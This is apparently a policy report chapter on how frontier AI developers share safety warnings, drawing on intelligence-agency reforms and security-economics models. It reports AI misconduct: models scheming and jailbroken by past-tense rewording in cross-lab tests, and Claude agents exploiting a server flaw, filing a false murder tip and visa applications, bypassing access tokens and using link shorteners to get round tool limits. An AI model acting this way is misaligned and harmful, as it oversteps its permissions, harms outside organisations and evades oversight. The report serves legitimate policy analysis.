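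The Forum has good reason to keep the content of warnings secret, since a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But it could publish how many warnings it handled in each category, and how many led a recipient to find or fix something, without telling an attacker anything useful. US intelligence agencies have more dangerous secrets, yet official reviewers interviewed hundreds of their staff and partners and published figures. The Forum's members have no outside auditor with that kind of access.

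Meserole told Congress that such channels should favour meaningful information over volume. The fusion centres' record supports him, because staff there produced hundreds of reports of little value. A low number of exchanges would therefore not prove that the agreement had failed. But without any figures, outsiders cannot tell whether members are sharing a few valuable warnings or hardly using the channel.

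### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Both published their results on 27 August. The tests covered flattery, deception, sabotage and self-preservation, which the Forum's categories leave out or include only indirectly.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI used the Claude models through the public API that software developers use. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests. Neither gave the other an unreleased model, so Anthropic did not test GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in early August.

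OpenAI's tests fell into four groups:

- *Instruction hierarchy* is about whether a model keeps to the instructions of the company deploying it when a user tries to override them. The Claude models did well. In one test, neither they nor o3 ever gave away a hidden password.
- On *jailbreaks*, the Claude models scored below o3 and o4-mini. They were most vulnerable to harmful requests reworded in the past tense, as if the user were asking about history.
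- *Hallucination* means stating false information as fact. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions, which kept them from inventing answers but made them less useful. o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more things up.
- *Scheming* means covertly working against the people in charge. o3 and Sonnet 4 did it least. Opus 4 did worse when it could reason at length before answering.

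Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, meaning no strong tendency to act against their developers' intentions. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped with misuse more readily and gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

These results are not a ranking of the two companies, as OpenAI warned. In one test, its staff had written the conversations to trip up OpenAI's own models and then replayed them to Claude, which may have made Claude look better. In the main jailbreak test, OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 disguises, and a program graded the answers. Staff who then read many of the answers concluded that most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's best models came from the program's grading mistakes. A rival that saw only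 the scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion, so a private exchange of test results would need to include the transcripts.

OpenAI seems to have gained more from Anthropic's choice of tests than from its findings. It said the findings mostly matched problems it was already working on, and it had launched GPT-5 by the time they came out. The tests included unfamiliar scenarios such as whistleblowing, and a developer can keep using a good test after the models it was first tried on are obsolete.

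The exercise also depended on goodwill between competitors. Shortly after the testing, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms of service that forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* describes the alleged breach as programmers using Claude while building new GPT models. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, OpenAI's Wojciech Zaremba says the dispute was unrelated to the tests, and Anthropic safety researcher Nicholas Carlini says he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

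OpenAI called the exercise a pilot and wrote about making future rounds easier, but more than a year later neither company appears to have announced a second round. Anthropic has kept testing rivals' models on its own, and in July 2026 it published simulations that included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Tests like these don't need a rival's agreement, so they can cover companies that share nothing. But the rival has no reason to relax its safeguards for the tester, and nobody tests Anthropic's models in return.

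### How companies scored on their 2023 promises

Developers had promised to share information well before the Forum's agreement. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. One commitment was to share information with other companies and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

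Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the companies had done what they promised. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every item. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

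Four of the items were about information sharing:

| Item | Companies that met it | Share of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 | 56.3% |
| Shares information with governments | 2 | 12.5% |
| Belongs to a forum or other mechanism for sharing | 16 | 100% |
| The forum or mechanism shares information on risks | 7 | 43.8% |

The perfect score in the third row is weak evidence that companies share information about risks. Every company earned it by belonging to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the consortium's members told one another anything about risks. Only seven companies got the point for belonging to a forum that does share such information, in most cases the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had agreed to let the institute test their models, were the two that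 shared non-public information with the government.

A low score is weak evidence that a company did not share information. The researchers gave a zero whenever they found no public proof of sharing, so private warnings to rivals would not have counted, and the companies had never promised to publish such proof. High scores are not much stronger evidence that a company did share, because they rest on what companies chose to write about themselves.

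The Forum's six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned a point or two, each worth only about 3 percentage points, which explains little of the gap. More likely, the companies that founded or joined the Forum already took safety work seriously and had the staff to write about it. The study's evidence ends three months before the members signed their agreement, so it cannot show whether the agreement changed anything.

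### Private exchange and publication

Most of what rivals are known to have learned from each other came from public documents. One kind is the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, its weaknesses and the tests it went through. Others are threat reports, which describe people who have misused a company's models, and incident disclosures, which describe particular events.

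| Route | What a rival gets | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The Forum's private channel | Working jailbreaks, threat indicators and details of dangerous capabilities | Unknown, but possibly the same day |
| System card | Test results and known weaknesses of a finished model | When the developer releases the model |
| Threat report | Names of attackers, their methods and the company's response | Every few months at best |
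| Incident disclosure | What happened, at first often without the cause | From about a day to seven weeks after discovery in the 2026 cases |

System cards are useful for comparing models' abilities. According to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Meserole cites, the model was the first to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill. Competitors could take this as a sign of what their own next models might do. But Anthropic's staff must have known the result before publishing it, and a rival testing a similar model in the meantime would have had no warning.

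How often AI developers publish threat reports varies by company. The Future of Life Institute counted eight from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, two from Anthropic and one from Google. It found none from Meta about its frontier models. OpenAI's reports name groups of attackers and describe how they work, which helps a rival recognise the same groups on its own service. However, OpenAI has usually banned the accounts by the time a report comes out. Threat indicators are the clearest case for a private channel, because they go out of date quickly and are awkward to publish during an investigation.

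Careful analysis takes longer to publish. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed the risk that Anthropic's models might contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's interests on their own initiative. They judged this risk to be very low but not negligible. The report came out in late October and described the models in use that summer. The delay allowed time for an internal review and another by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. Even a few months late, the reviewed argument is useful to a rival that wants to improve its own methods of assessing risk.

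A company can disclose an incident much faster if it accepts that the first version will be incomplete. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within about two days of discovering it. According to Common Dreams, the company said it was sharing preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened". The full report took another five weeks.

A private channel could have carried the details during those five weeks, including the transcripts that John Schulman asked for in July. It would not have helped Schulman, whose company, Thinking Machines, is not a member of the Forum. It also would not have helped the UK's AI Security Institute, whose own tests went wrong a few days after OpenAI's announcement. Both had to rely on what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish or tell them directly.

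## Why keeping quiet can pay

A frontier developer that warns its rivals about a failure bears nearly all the cost of the warning, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The costs take several forms:

- The developer gives up lead time. It may have spent months working out why its agents ignore restrictions, and a rival can read the answer in an afternoon.
- Its reputation may suffer, because customers hear about its failure while a rival's similar one is still secret.
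- A written account of what went wrong can help regulators and people who sue the company.
- Staff must find out what happened before they can explain it, and they are often the people the company most needs elsewhere.

Responding to an incident can take considerable work. After finding a fourth break-in by one of its models in August 2026, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, the records of what its models wrote and did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan for signs of internet access and a second in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts the first had picked out. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved teams to security work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before going back. Most of this work was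 needed to fix the problem whether or not Anthropic disclosed it, but a company that keeps quiet can stop early without anyone noticing.

A developer that shares a warning lowers the chance of a disaster that would bring distrust or new restrictions on the whole industry. It may also learn something useful in return. This seems to have happened to OpenAI within about two weeks of its public notice of 21 July. The notice prompted a search at Anthropic, which exposed the contractor Irregular's faulty test environments, which OpenAI's models had also used.

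Preparing to share can help a company even before anyone else reads the material. Anthropic was gathering transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator, when it noticed a set that its July search had missed. That set contained the fourth break-in, from January. A company is less certain to get something back from rivals, because that depends on repeated dealings and on whether it can tell when the others are holding back.

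### An invented example

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous failure in testing and could report it to one rival (all figures here are invented). If the rival repeated the failure, the total harm to everyone would be $10 billion. The report lowers the chance of that by 2 percentage points, so it is worth $200 million on average (0.02 × $10 billion). The developer that shares gets 30 percent of this, or $60 million, because it avoids some of the regulation and lost trust that would follow a rival's disaster. The other $140 million goes to the rival and the public. Reporting the failure costs the developer $100 million in lost lead, damage to its reputation, legal risk and staff time.

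The developer keeps quiet, since it would pay $100 million to gain $60 million, although the report is worth twice what it costs.

The cost to society is less than the developer's $100 million loss, because part of that loss is a transfer. Suppose $60 million of it is business that moves to the rival. The rival gains that money, so society loses only the other $40 million, and sharing would leave it $160 million better off. In principle the rival could pay for the report, but it can't judge what a warning is worth until it has heard it, and by then it has little reason to pay.

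Fairly small changes would reverse the decision:

| Change to the example | Sharer's gain | Sharer's cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $100 million | Keep quiet |
| The sharer receives 60 percent of the benefit | $120 million | $100 million | Share |
| The report lowers the chance of a repeat by 4 points | $120 million | $100 million | Share |
| No business moves to the rival | $60 million | $40 million | Share |
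| Five rivals benefit equally from the same report | $300 million | $100 million | Share |

The Frontier Model Forum's limits on the use of shared information should reduce how much business the sharer loses to a rival, and its channel lets one report reach five rivals at once. The $300 million figure is optimistic, though, because some of the five may already know about the problem, and telling more competitors would probably also cost the sharer more.

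### Two models of security sharing

Economists worked on a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging firms to exchange computer security information through industry bodies called information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect one set of data. Firm 1 chooses its security spending, x₁, to make the following total as small as possible:

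P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

Here L₁ is what a breach would cost the firm, and P is the chance of a breach. P falls as the firm spends more and as firm 2 shares more with it. Firm 2 shares a fraction θ₂ of what its own spending, x₂, produces.

In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of security work received from the other firm protects a firm as well as a dollar it spends itself. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million if it were alone, and a firm that shares passes on half of its work. These figures are also invented, but the results follow from the model's equations. Both firms end up equally secure in every row.

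| | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |
| Both share | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
| Only firm 2 shares | $5 million | $10 million |

Both firms save money if both share, but firm 1 does best if firm 2 shares and firm 1 does not. Without firm 1's help, firm 2 has to keep spending the full $10 million, and firm 1 receives half of that larger effort. Benefiting from others' effort without contributing is called free-riding. Firm 2 has the same incentive. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if each firm decides for itself how much to share, neither shares anything.

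Enforced sharing would always lower each firm's total expected cost. But its security might not improve, because a firm that receives help cuts its own security spending. In one numerical example, the firm cuts spending so much that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is still better off because it saves more than the extra risk costs it.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that the other members actually suffer, minus a fixed subsidy. Each firm would then care about a rival's breach as much as its own. To set the charges, the sharing body would have to know what every member could lose and how far spending would reduce the risk. It is hard to imagine anyone working that out for an accident with a frontier model. Their limited evidence on real behaviour fitted their pessimism. In a 2002 survey, about 48 percent of respondents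 said their company told no one after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an ISAC.

The model leaves out competition for customers. Gordon and colleagues assume that a breach at one firm has no effect on the other's profits, and they acknowledge that a firm that gained from its rival's breach would have a further reason to keep quiet. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, put competition in. Their two firms sell similar products. Each decides how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then sets its price. Demand for firm 1's product shifts by

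t₁ − k·t₂ + d·t₂·s₂ − g(s₁, s₂)

where t is a firm's investment in security and s is the fraction of its information that it shares. The term k·t₂ represents customers who leave because the rival looks safer. The term d·t₂·s₂ represents the trust firm 1 gains when customers know that its rival is helping it. The last term, g, is the cost of leaks, which grows as firm 1 shares more, because news of its breaches may get out.

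Gal-Or and Ghose found that closer competition leads to more sharing, provided that k is not too large. When firm 1 shares, firm 2's product becomes more attractive and firm 2 raises its price, which lets firm 1 charge more as well. Firms with more similar products would otherwise undercut each other more, so they gain more from this weaker price competition. Larger firms also share more. But neither firm shares everything, and both share less than would be best for the firms and their customers together.

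The two firms share more if one commits first and the other follows. OpenAI's notice of 21 July and Anthropic's nine days later look like an example, but OpenAI had little choice about going first, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

### How far the models fit AI developers

The result about competition probably doesn't apply to AI, because it depends on customers knowing that rivals share and liking it. The Forum's exchanges are private, so customers can hardly respond to them. A public report about a model that broke into real systems may make people trust every company's models less. Gal-Or and Ghose found that if sharing lowers demand for the other firm's product, neither firm shares at all.

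They also found that firms have less reason to share when the savings from shared information grow with sales, because a rival can then serve each customer more cheaply and cut its price. Many AI safeguards have costs that grow with use, such as a filter that checks every query. Among the intelligence agencies, overlap seems to have made sharing harder, as it did between the FBI and immigration investigators. But the agencies sell nothing, so they cannot gain from higher prices.

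The free-riding model is also too pessimistic in one respect. Gordon and colleagues assume that receiving information never makes a firm's own security spending more worthwhile. In a footnote, they call the opposite case unrealistic and add that spending would then rise. Yet OpenAI's notice in July 2026 led Anthropic to do more security work. If recipients respond this way, sharing can benefit a firm even in the model, as long as both firms share, because a rival that does more security work has more information to give back. A warning about a danger that nobody had noticed probably prompts extra work more often than advice on fixing a familiar one.

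The model is too optimistic in another respect, because its firms bear all the harm from their own breaches. When an AI agent breaks into another organisation's systems, much of the harm falls on that organisation, so the agent's developer has less reason to prevent the breach than a firm in the model would. A developer that received help and cut its own spending on prevention could save money while leaving outsiders at greater risk.

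### What candour cost Anthropic in October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of misbehaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got round tokens or fees that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier.

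The case that drew the most sympathy for the victims involved the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a site about unsolved murders, it submitted a false tip, posing as someone who might know about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

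The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 of those days. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable. They had good reason to object to slow detection, but a company that never searched its records would have avoided the criticism.

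The federal government's response was harsher. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. The White House's AI task force spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems and announced that all AI companies must now disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm. It did not say how it would punish companies that failed to comply. The headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, gave the most alarming part of the news. The reaction seems to have been strong more because of whose websites were involved than because of the damage done.

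Anthropic's report was less useful to rivals than it could have been because it left out the names of the organisations and some details of each case. Anthropic did this partly because the organisations had asked it to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Still, another developer could use the four descriptions to search its own records for agents that submit forms or shorten links when they shouldn't.

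Whether silence would have cost Anthropic more depends on the chance of someone finding out. If exposure after a cover-up costs five times as much as owning up, silence is cheaper only when the chance of exposure is below one in five. The factor of five is a guess, but it helps to separate the cases:

- The visa applications were sitting in a federal department's records, and officials could have investigated them at any time. Anthropic was probably better off reporting them.
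- The false tip was in a spam folder, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. On its own, it might well have stayed secret.
- For a near miss in a company's own tests, silence will nearly always be cheaper unless an employee or outside reviewer reveals it.

The task force's demand makes it riskier for a company to stay silent about incidents that affect outsiders. It does not mention near misses or require the company to tell its rivals directly.

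### Does one company's disaster hurt them all?

Some people expect developers to share safety knowledge willingly, even while they guard the methods that make their models more capable. They argue that if a chatbot can't solve a problem, a competitor can easily show that its own chatbot can, and the customer switches. But if a chatbot blackmails someone, the competitor will struggle to prove that its own never would, because such failures are rare, and the customer may lose trust in AI altogether. A rival's safety failure could therefore do a developer a lot of harm, and the developer loses little by helping to prevent it. Even if this argument is right, companies would spend too little on safety, because each receives only part of the benefit of its own work.

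The White House's reaction in October supports the idea that one developer's troubles affect the others. Anthropic made the disclosure, but the new demands apply to every AI company. The sharer's part of the benefit in the invented example may be well above 30 percent. Developers also publish a good deal of safety research. Anthropic released the transcript of one of its model's break-ins "so others can build on our analysis".

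However, the argument works better for research than for incidents. A company gains credit by publishing research, but when it reports an incident, customers learn which company failed. Google's decision to keep three break-ins from the public for seven weeks is easier to explain if it expected to suffer most of the damage itself. When Anthropic released its transcript, the break-in was already public and most of the harm to its reputation had been done.

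Some safety work also gives a company an advantage over its rivals. Customers quickly notice if one model refuses harmless questions and another answers them. A developer that learns how to make its agents stop at a restriction, instead of looking for a way round it, can more easily sell them to a bank or hospital. It therefore has the same reason to keep the method secret as it would with any other product improvement.

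The larger an accident at one company, the more it hurts the others. A catastrophe that killed thousands of people could lead governments to shut down much of the industry, so developers should be most willing to share warnings about risks on that scale. The Forum's agreement concentrates on such risks. A false tip in a spam folder mostly damages the company responsible, so reporting it hurts that company more than it helps rivals. But small incidents can be early signs of large ones, as the agents' messages at OpenAI were in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

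### Promotion through another agency

US intelligence agencies tried to reward individual officers for cooperating. Officers had previously risked punishment for sharing a secret improperly but not for withholding one. The reform act of 2004 required the new Director of National Intelligence to make service in more than one agency a condition of promotion to certain posts. Congress wanted the scheme to follow the military's example as far as practical. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, military officers generally needed an assignment with another service before becoming generals or admirals.

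The director's office issued its rules in 2006 and 2007 and phased them in over several years. Civilians who wanted to reach the senior ranks would normally have to spend at least a year in another agency or in a joint body such as the National Counterterrorism Center. The office called this joint duty and allowed waivers for some posts.

Joint duty gave ambitious officers a reason to learn how another agency worked and whom to call there. It is much less clear whether they shared more as a result. GAO reviewed the programme in 2012 and found that the director's office lacked an overall strategy for it. People from many agencies worked side by side at the National Counterterrorism Center, but this had not been enough to expose the airliner plot of December 2009. In 2017 the inspectors general found that officials still relied on personal relationships to share information, which may partly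 reflect the programme's success, since joint duty creates such relationships.

The requirement also rewards officers for the posting itself, even if they spend a year at another agency and pass on nothing useful. Promoting people whose warnings another agency had used would reward useful sharing more directly, but someone would have to track what happened to each warning.

AI companies would find joint duty hard to copy, since nobody can require a manager at OpenAI to spend a year at Google. People do move between rivals, as John Schulman did, but they can't freely take their old employer's incident reports with them. A developer could more easily give bonuses to staff whose warnings helped another company find a problem. But developers, unlike the agencies, have no common employer that benefits whichever of them uses the warning. In the invented example, the developer would be rewarding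 its staff for a warning that lost it $40 million.

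## Classification, trade secrets and dangerous knowledge

Secrecy can stop people from sharing information even when they would gain by sharing it. In US intelligence agencies, the classification system controls who may read a document. AI developers have no such system, but they guard trade secrets and customer data, and some of their test findings would help an attacker.

### Why a clearance is not enough

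The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. To read it, an official needs a clearance at that level, which the government grants after a background check. Three further rules can still keep the official from seeing a report:

- *Need to know* means that the official's own job must require the report.
- *Compartments* are separate channels for especially sensitive material, such as intercepted messages. Each has its own list of approved readers, and a top-secret clearance alone does not open any of them.
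- *Originator control* lets the agency that produced a report decide who else may receive it. An FBI analyst with such a report from the CIA cannot forward it to a colleague without the CIA's permission. A-Space, the analysts' shared platform, needed an exemption from this rule.

The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Intelligence Information* describes two cases from late 2009 in which staff with security clearances could not see information they needed. In November, an Army major, Nidal Hasan, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a military base in Texas. The FBI already knew that he had contacted the subject of one of its terrorism investigations. A Senate committee found that staff on loan to the FBI's terrorism task forces often lacked adequate access to databases, even though the FBI relied on these staff to lead investigations. After an attempted airliner bombing that December,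 another committee found that some FBI counterterrorism analysts could not open all the relevant reports. Poor search tools and training also contributed, so wider access alone might not have prevented either failure.

### Why officials classify too much

ODNI's directive on markings, *ICD 710*, tells authors to use the lowest appropriate classification and the least restrictive controls, but they have little reason to obey it. An analyst who marks a report too low may expose a source and lose her job. If she marks it too high, the harm falls on people in other agencies who never see the report and can't complain because they don't know it exists. The 9/11 Commission found that nobody had to pay the long-term costs of over-classification, though it considered them substantial.

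*Information Sharing as a Form of Secrecy* (Secrecy News, 2009) cites Bill Leonard, a former head of the office that oversees classification, who wanted the government to cut its classification activity by at least 90 percent. That figure was his own judgement, since he had no way to measure the right amount. The article also notes that "information sharing" in government means sharing among approved insiders, so it can grow without the public learning more. The same is true of sharing through the Frontier Model Forum's private channel.

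### The tearline

The 9/11 Commission wanted intelligence agencies to separate a report's facts from its sources and methods. The agencies do this mainly with a tearline, a line in the report below which the author writes for a wider readership.

Suppose the NSA intercepts a phone call about a plan to bomb a railway station in Chicago. The full report names the man whose phone the NSA tapped and explains how. The text below the tearline says only that a terrorist group plans to attack the station, and roughly when. The police can guard the station without learning that anyone is listening to the phone.

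Since September 2012, ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* has required agencies to write tearlines for most originator-controlled reports that contain threat information. An official who needs a tearline that doesn't exist can ask for one and suggest the wording. The agency generally has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent. If it refuses, it must explain why, and the official can appeal to the head of the agency.

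The directive also covers warnings that nobody has evaluated yet. If one identifies a specific American target or method of attack, the agency must issue an unclassified tearline and label the source "potentially credible" or "undetermined". AI developers could use similar labels. In early July 2026, for example, OpenAI could have told rivals that its agents had taken over an internal service, and marked what it did not yet understand as undetermined.

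The exceptions are broad, however. Agencies may leave out seven kinds of material, including anything from a compartment, and an agency head can exempt more if the Director of National Intelligence agrees. The agency that wants to protect the secret also writes the tearline, so it can make the text too vague to use.

### The duty to provide

An official can only ask for a tearline if she knows the report exists. In January 2009 the Director of National Intelligence tried to solve this by issuing Intelligence Community Directive 501, which separated discovery (finding out in a search that a document exists) from access (reading it). The directive required agencies to make everything they collected or wrote discoverable by authorised staff, unless the director decided otherwise. It described the agencies as "stewards" of their information, with a "responsibility to provide" it. Nextgov's *DNI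 releases new information-sharing policy* (2009) reports that the agencies also planned to link their largest foreign intelligence databases.

In May, ODNI's *Sensitive Review Board and Information Sharing Dispute Resolution Process* (2009) set the rules for disputes. The rules shifted the burden of proof from the person requesting a document to the agency holding it. The agency had to accept the requester's stated need unless it had specific information to the contrary. To refuse, it generally had to state in writing "specific, articulable facts" showing that the risk significantly outweighed her need. If she disagreed, the dispute could go through the following steps.

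| Step | Business days allowed |
|---|---|
| The agency holding the document explains its refusal | 10 |
| The requester's own agency consults her and decides whether to dispute it | 5 |
| Review boards from both agencies try to settle the matter | 7 |
| The boards send it to the director's office | 3 |
| The office checks the file and passes it on | 15 |
| The director decides | No limit |

These steps add up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the director sees the case. About three weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI learned that two of the hijackers might be in the country. Officials could ask for a faster review when lives were at risk, but the rules set no deadline for one.

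The agencies only partly followed the directive. Secrecy News noted that guidance on exempting information from discovery appeared within four months of the instruction to make everything discoverable. The failures at Fort Hood and on the Detroit flight came later the same year. When GAO reported in 2023, the wider government plan of 2013 still had neither the common labels nor the automatic access rules that searches across agencies depend on. The review boards were supposed to report how many requests and disputes they handled, which would be the best evidence of compliance, but ODNI does not seem to have published the figures. In July 2026, ODNI's web page *Information Sharing and Audit Data* still described the "responsibility to provide".

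### WikiLeaks and Snowden

In 2010 the website WikiLeaks began publishing hundreds of thousands of US military and diplomatic documents. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied them from SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for material up to the secret level. According to Takai and Ferguson's *Joint Statement for the Record* (2011), the network had between 400,000 and 500,000 Pentagon users, and much of the data on it had little or no access control. The diplomatic cables came from a State Department database, which Time's *State Pulls the Plug On SIPRNet* links to the drive for more information sharing after 2001.

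The State Department disconnected the database from SIPRNet in November 2010. Kennedy (2011), in *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, told the Senate that the database was still available on a smaller network and that the department still sent cables automatically to more than 65 agencies. These agencies received only cables on subjects they had requested in advance. A SIPRNet user could no longer come across a cable that nobody had thought to send, which was the kind of discovery the 2009 directive was meant to encourage. Kennedy said the department was considering a search tool that would show only details such as a cable's subject line, so that readers could request the text.

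The Pentagon mostly restricted copying. It blocked SIPRNet computers from writing to discs and memory sticks, except for about 12 percent where the work required it. It put those under strict controls, such as requiring two people to be present. New software reported attempts to copy files. The Pentagon also planned to issue smart cards to 500,000 users by the end of 2012 so that it could tell who was reading what.

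President Obama extended this approach to the whole government in *Executive Order 13587* (White House, 2011), which called for both sharing and protecting classified information. The standards that followed required agencies to monitor how employees used classified networks, according to Federal News Network's *Obama issues agencies new policies for combating insider threats* (2012).

These measures did not stop Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii. Between August 2012 and May 2013 he took about 1.5 million documents, and newspapers began publishing some of them that June. Officials told NPR (2013) that the leaked files had been in a file-sharing area where NSA staff could read and discuss them. According to Computer Weekly's *NSA reveals how Snowden accessed secret Prism files*, agencies had set up such areas because of the failure to "connect the dots" before 2001. Snowden's duties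 as a systems administrator included moving especially sensitive documents to a safer place.

The NSA responded with 40 security measures. Its director, Keith Alexander, said administrators would have to work in pairs when they opened sensitive data, according to HuffPost. The Washington Times (2013) reported that he also planned to cut 90 percent of administrator posts. In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures.

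The Department of Defense Inspector General audited seven of these measures in 2016. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partly. It had failed to monitor all staff with special access, and to reduce either their number or the number of people allowed to move data on removable media. Auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017) adds that the agency had no overall strategy for the work.

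### What wide access costs

The chance of a leak grows with the number of readers. If one user in 500,000 leaked each year (an invented rate), a network with 500,000 users would have about one leak a year, and one with 5,000 users about one a century. The damage from each leak depends on how much one person can copy. The State Department reduced the number of readers. The Pentagon instead limited what each reader could copy, and this did much less harm to sharing. But these limits are weaker against administrators such as Snowden, who need broad access to run the system.

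Controls can also be expensive. The security expert Bruce Schneier notes in *Protecting Against Leakers* that requiring two people for a task can double staff costs. Controls also take longer to build than cutting off access does. The State Department disconnected its database at once, whereas three years after Snowden's leaks the NSA still could not monitor all its privileged users. Organizations are therefore likely to respond to a leak by restricting sharing before they improve their controls.

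A channel between AI companies could be much smaller. If each of the Forum's six members admitted 50 safety staff, 300 people would have access. They would have no government clearances, though, and many might later work for a competitor.

### What AI developers keep secret

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A company that gives one to a rival without binding limits can lose legal protection for it. Intelligence agencies face a different problem. The CIA loses little if the FBI learns a source's name and keeps it safe, but if Google learns how OpenAI trains its agents, OpenAI loses some of its lead even if Google tells nobody. A tearline hides how an agency learned something, which the reader seldom needs to know. If a training method caused an AI incident, though, a rival may need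 to know about that method.

Transcripts are sensitive because they show how a model reasons through a task, and a rival with enough of them could train its own model on them, which is called distillation. They may also contain customers' private data. Companies can exchange hashed prompts instead, but changing one word produces a different hash, so the method only catches exact copies. Competitors can also learn what a company is about to sell from the results of an unreleased model.

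Some information is also an information hazard, which is true information that could help someone cause harm. A working jailbreak is the simplest example. It often works on several companies' models, so rivals need to hear about it, but publishing it before they have all fixed the problem helps attackers. Tests of a model's biological abilities are harder to handle. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network*, warns that the methods testers use to draw out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse it. Even the results could point an attacker towards an approach that had not seemed promising.

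### The argument over unpublished safety research

Critics say that AI companies also withhold safety research to protect their business. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. The same year, former Google DeepMind researchers said the company had become reluctant to release papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than theirs. It had also introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers at Anthropic have said they are generally free to publish, although teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

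That effort probably explains much of the gap, since many results are too small to be worth a paper. Companies can also argue that some safety work is dangerous to release or hard to separate from work on capabilities. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to make models do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into successful commercial chatbots. As Thurnherr notes, research that makes AI systems safer tends to make them more reliable too.

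The risk of misuse is a good reason to keep a jailbreak from the public, but a poor reason to withhold it from a rival's safety team, which can receive it privately and use it only for the purposes the Forum's agreement permits. The six-month embargo also seems intended more to protect a company's commercial lead than to prevent harm, because that lead shrinks in six months while many dangerous details stay dangerous. But the embargo covers generative AI research in general, so it is weak evidence about safety work.

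Companies could make the dispute easier to settle by exchanging lists of their unpublished safety studies, with a reason for withholding each one. This would work like the State Department's proposed search of subject lines. Some titles would have to be vague, since "Agents learn to evade monitoring after longer training" reveals a result.

### Dividing up an incident report

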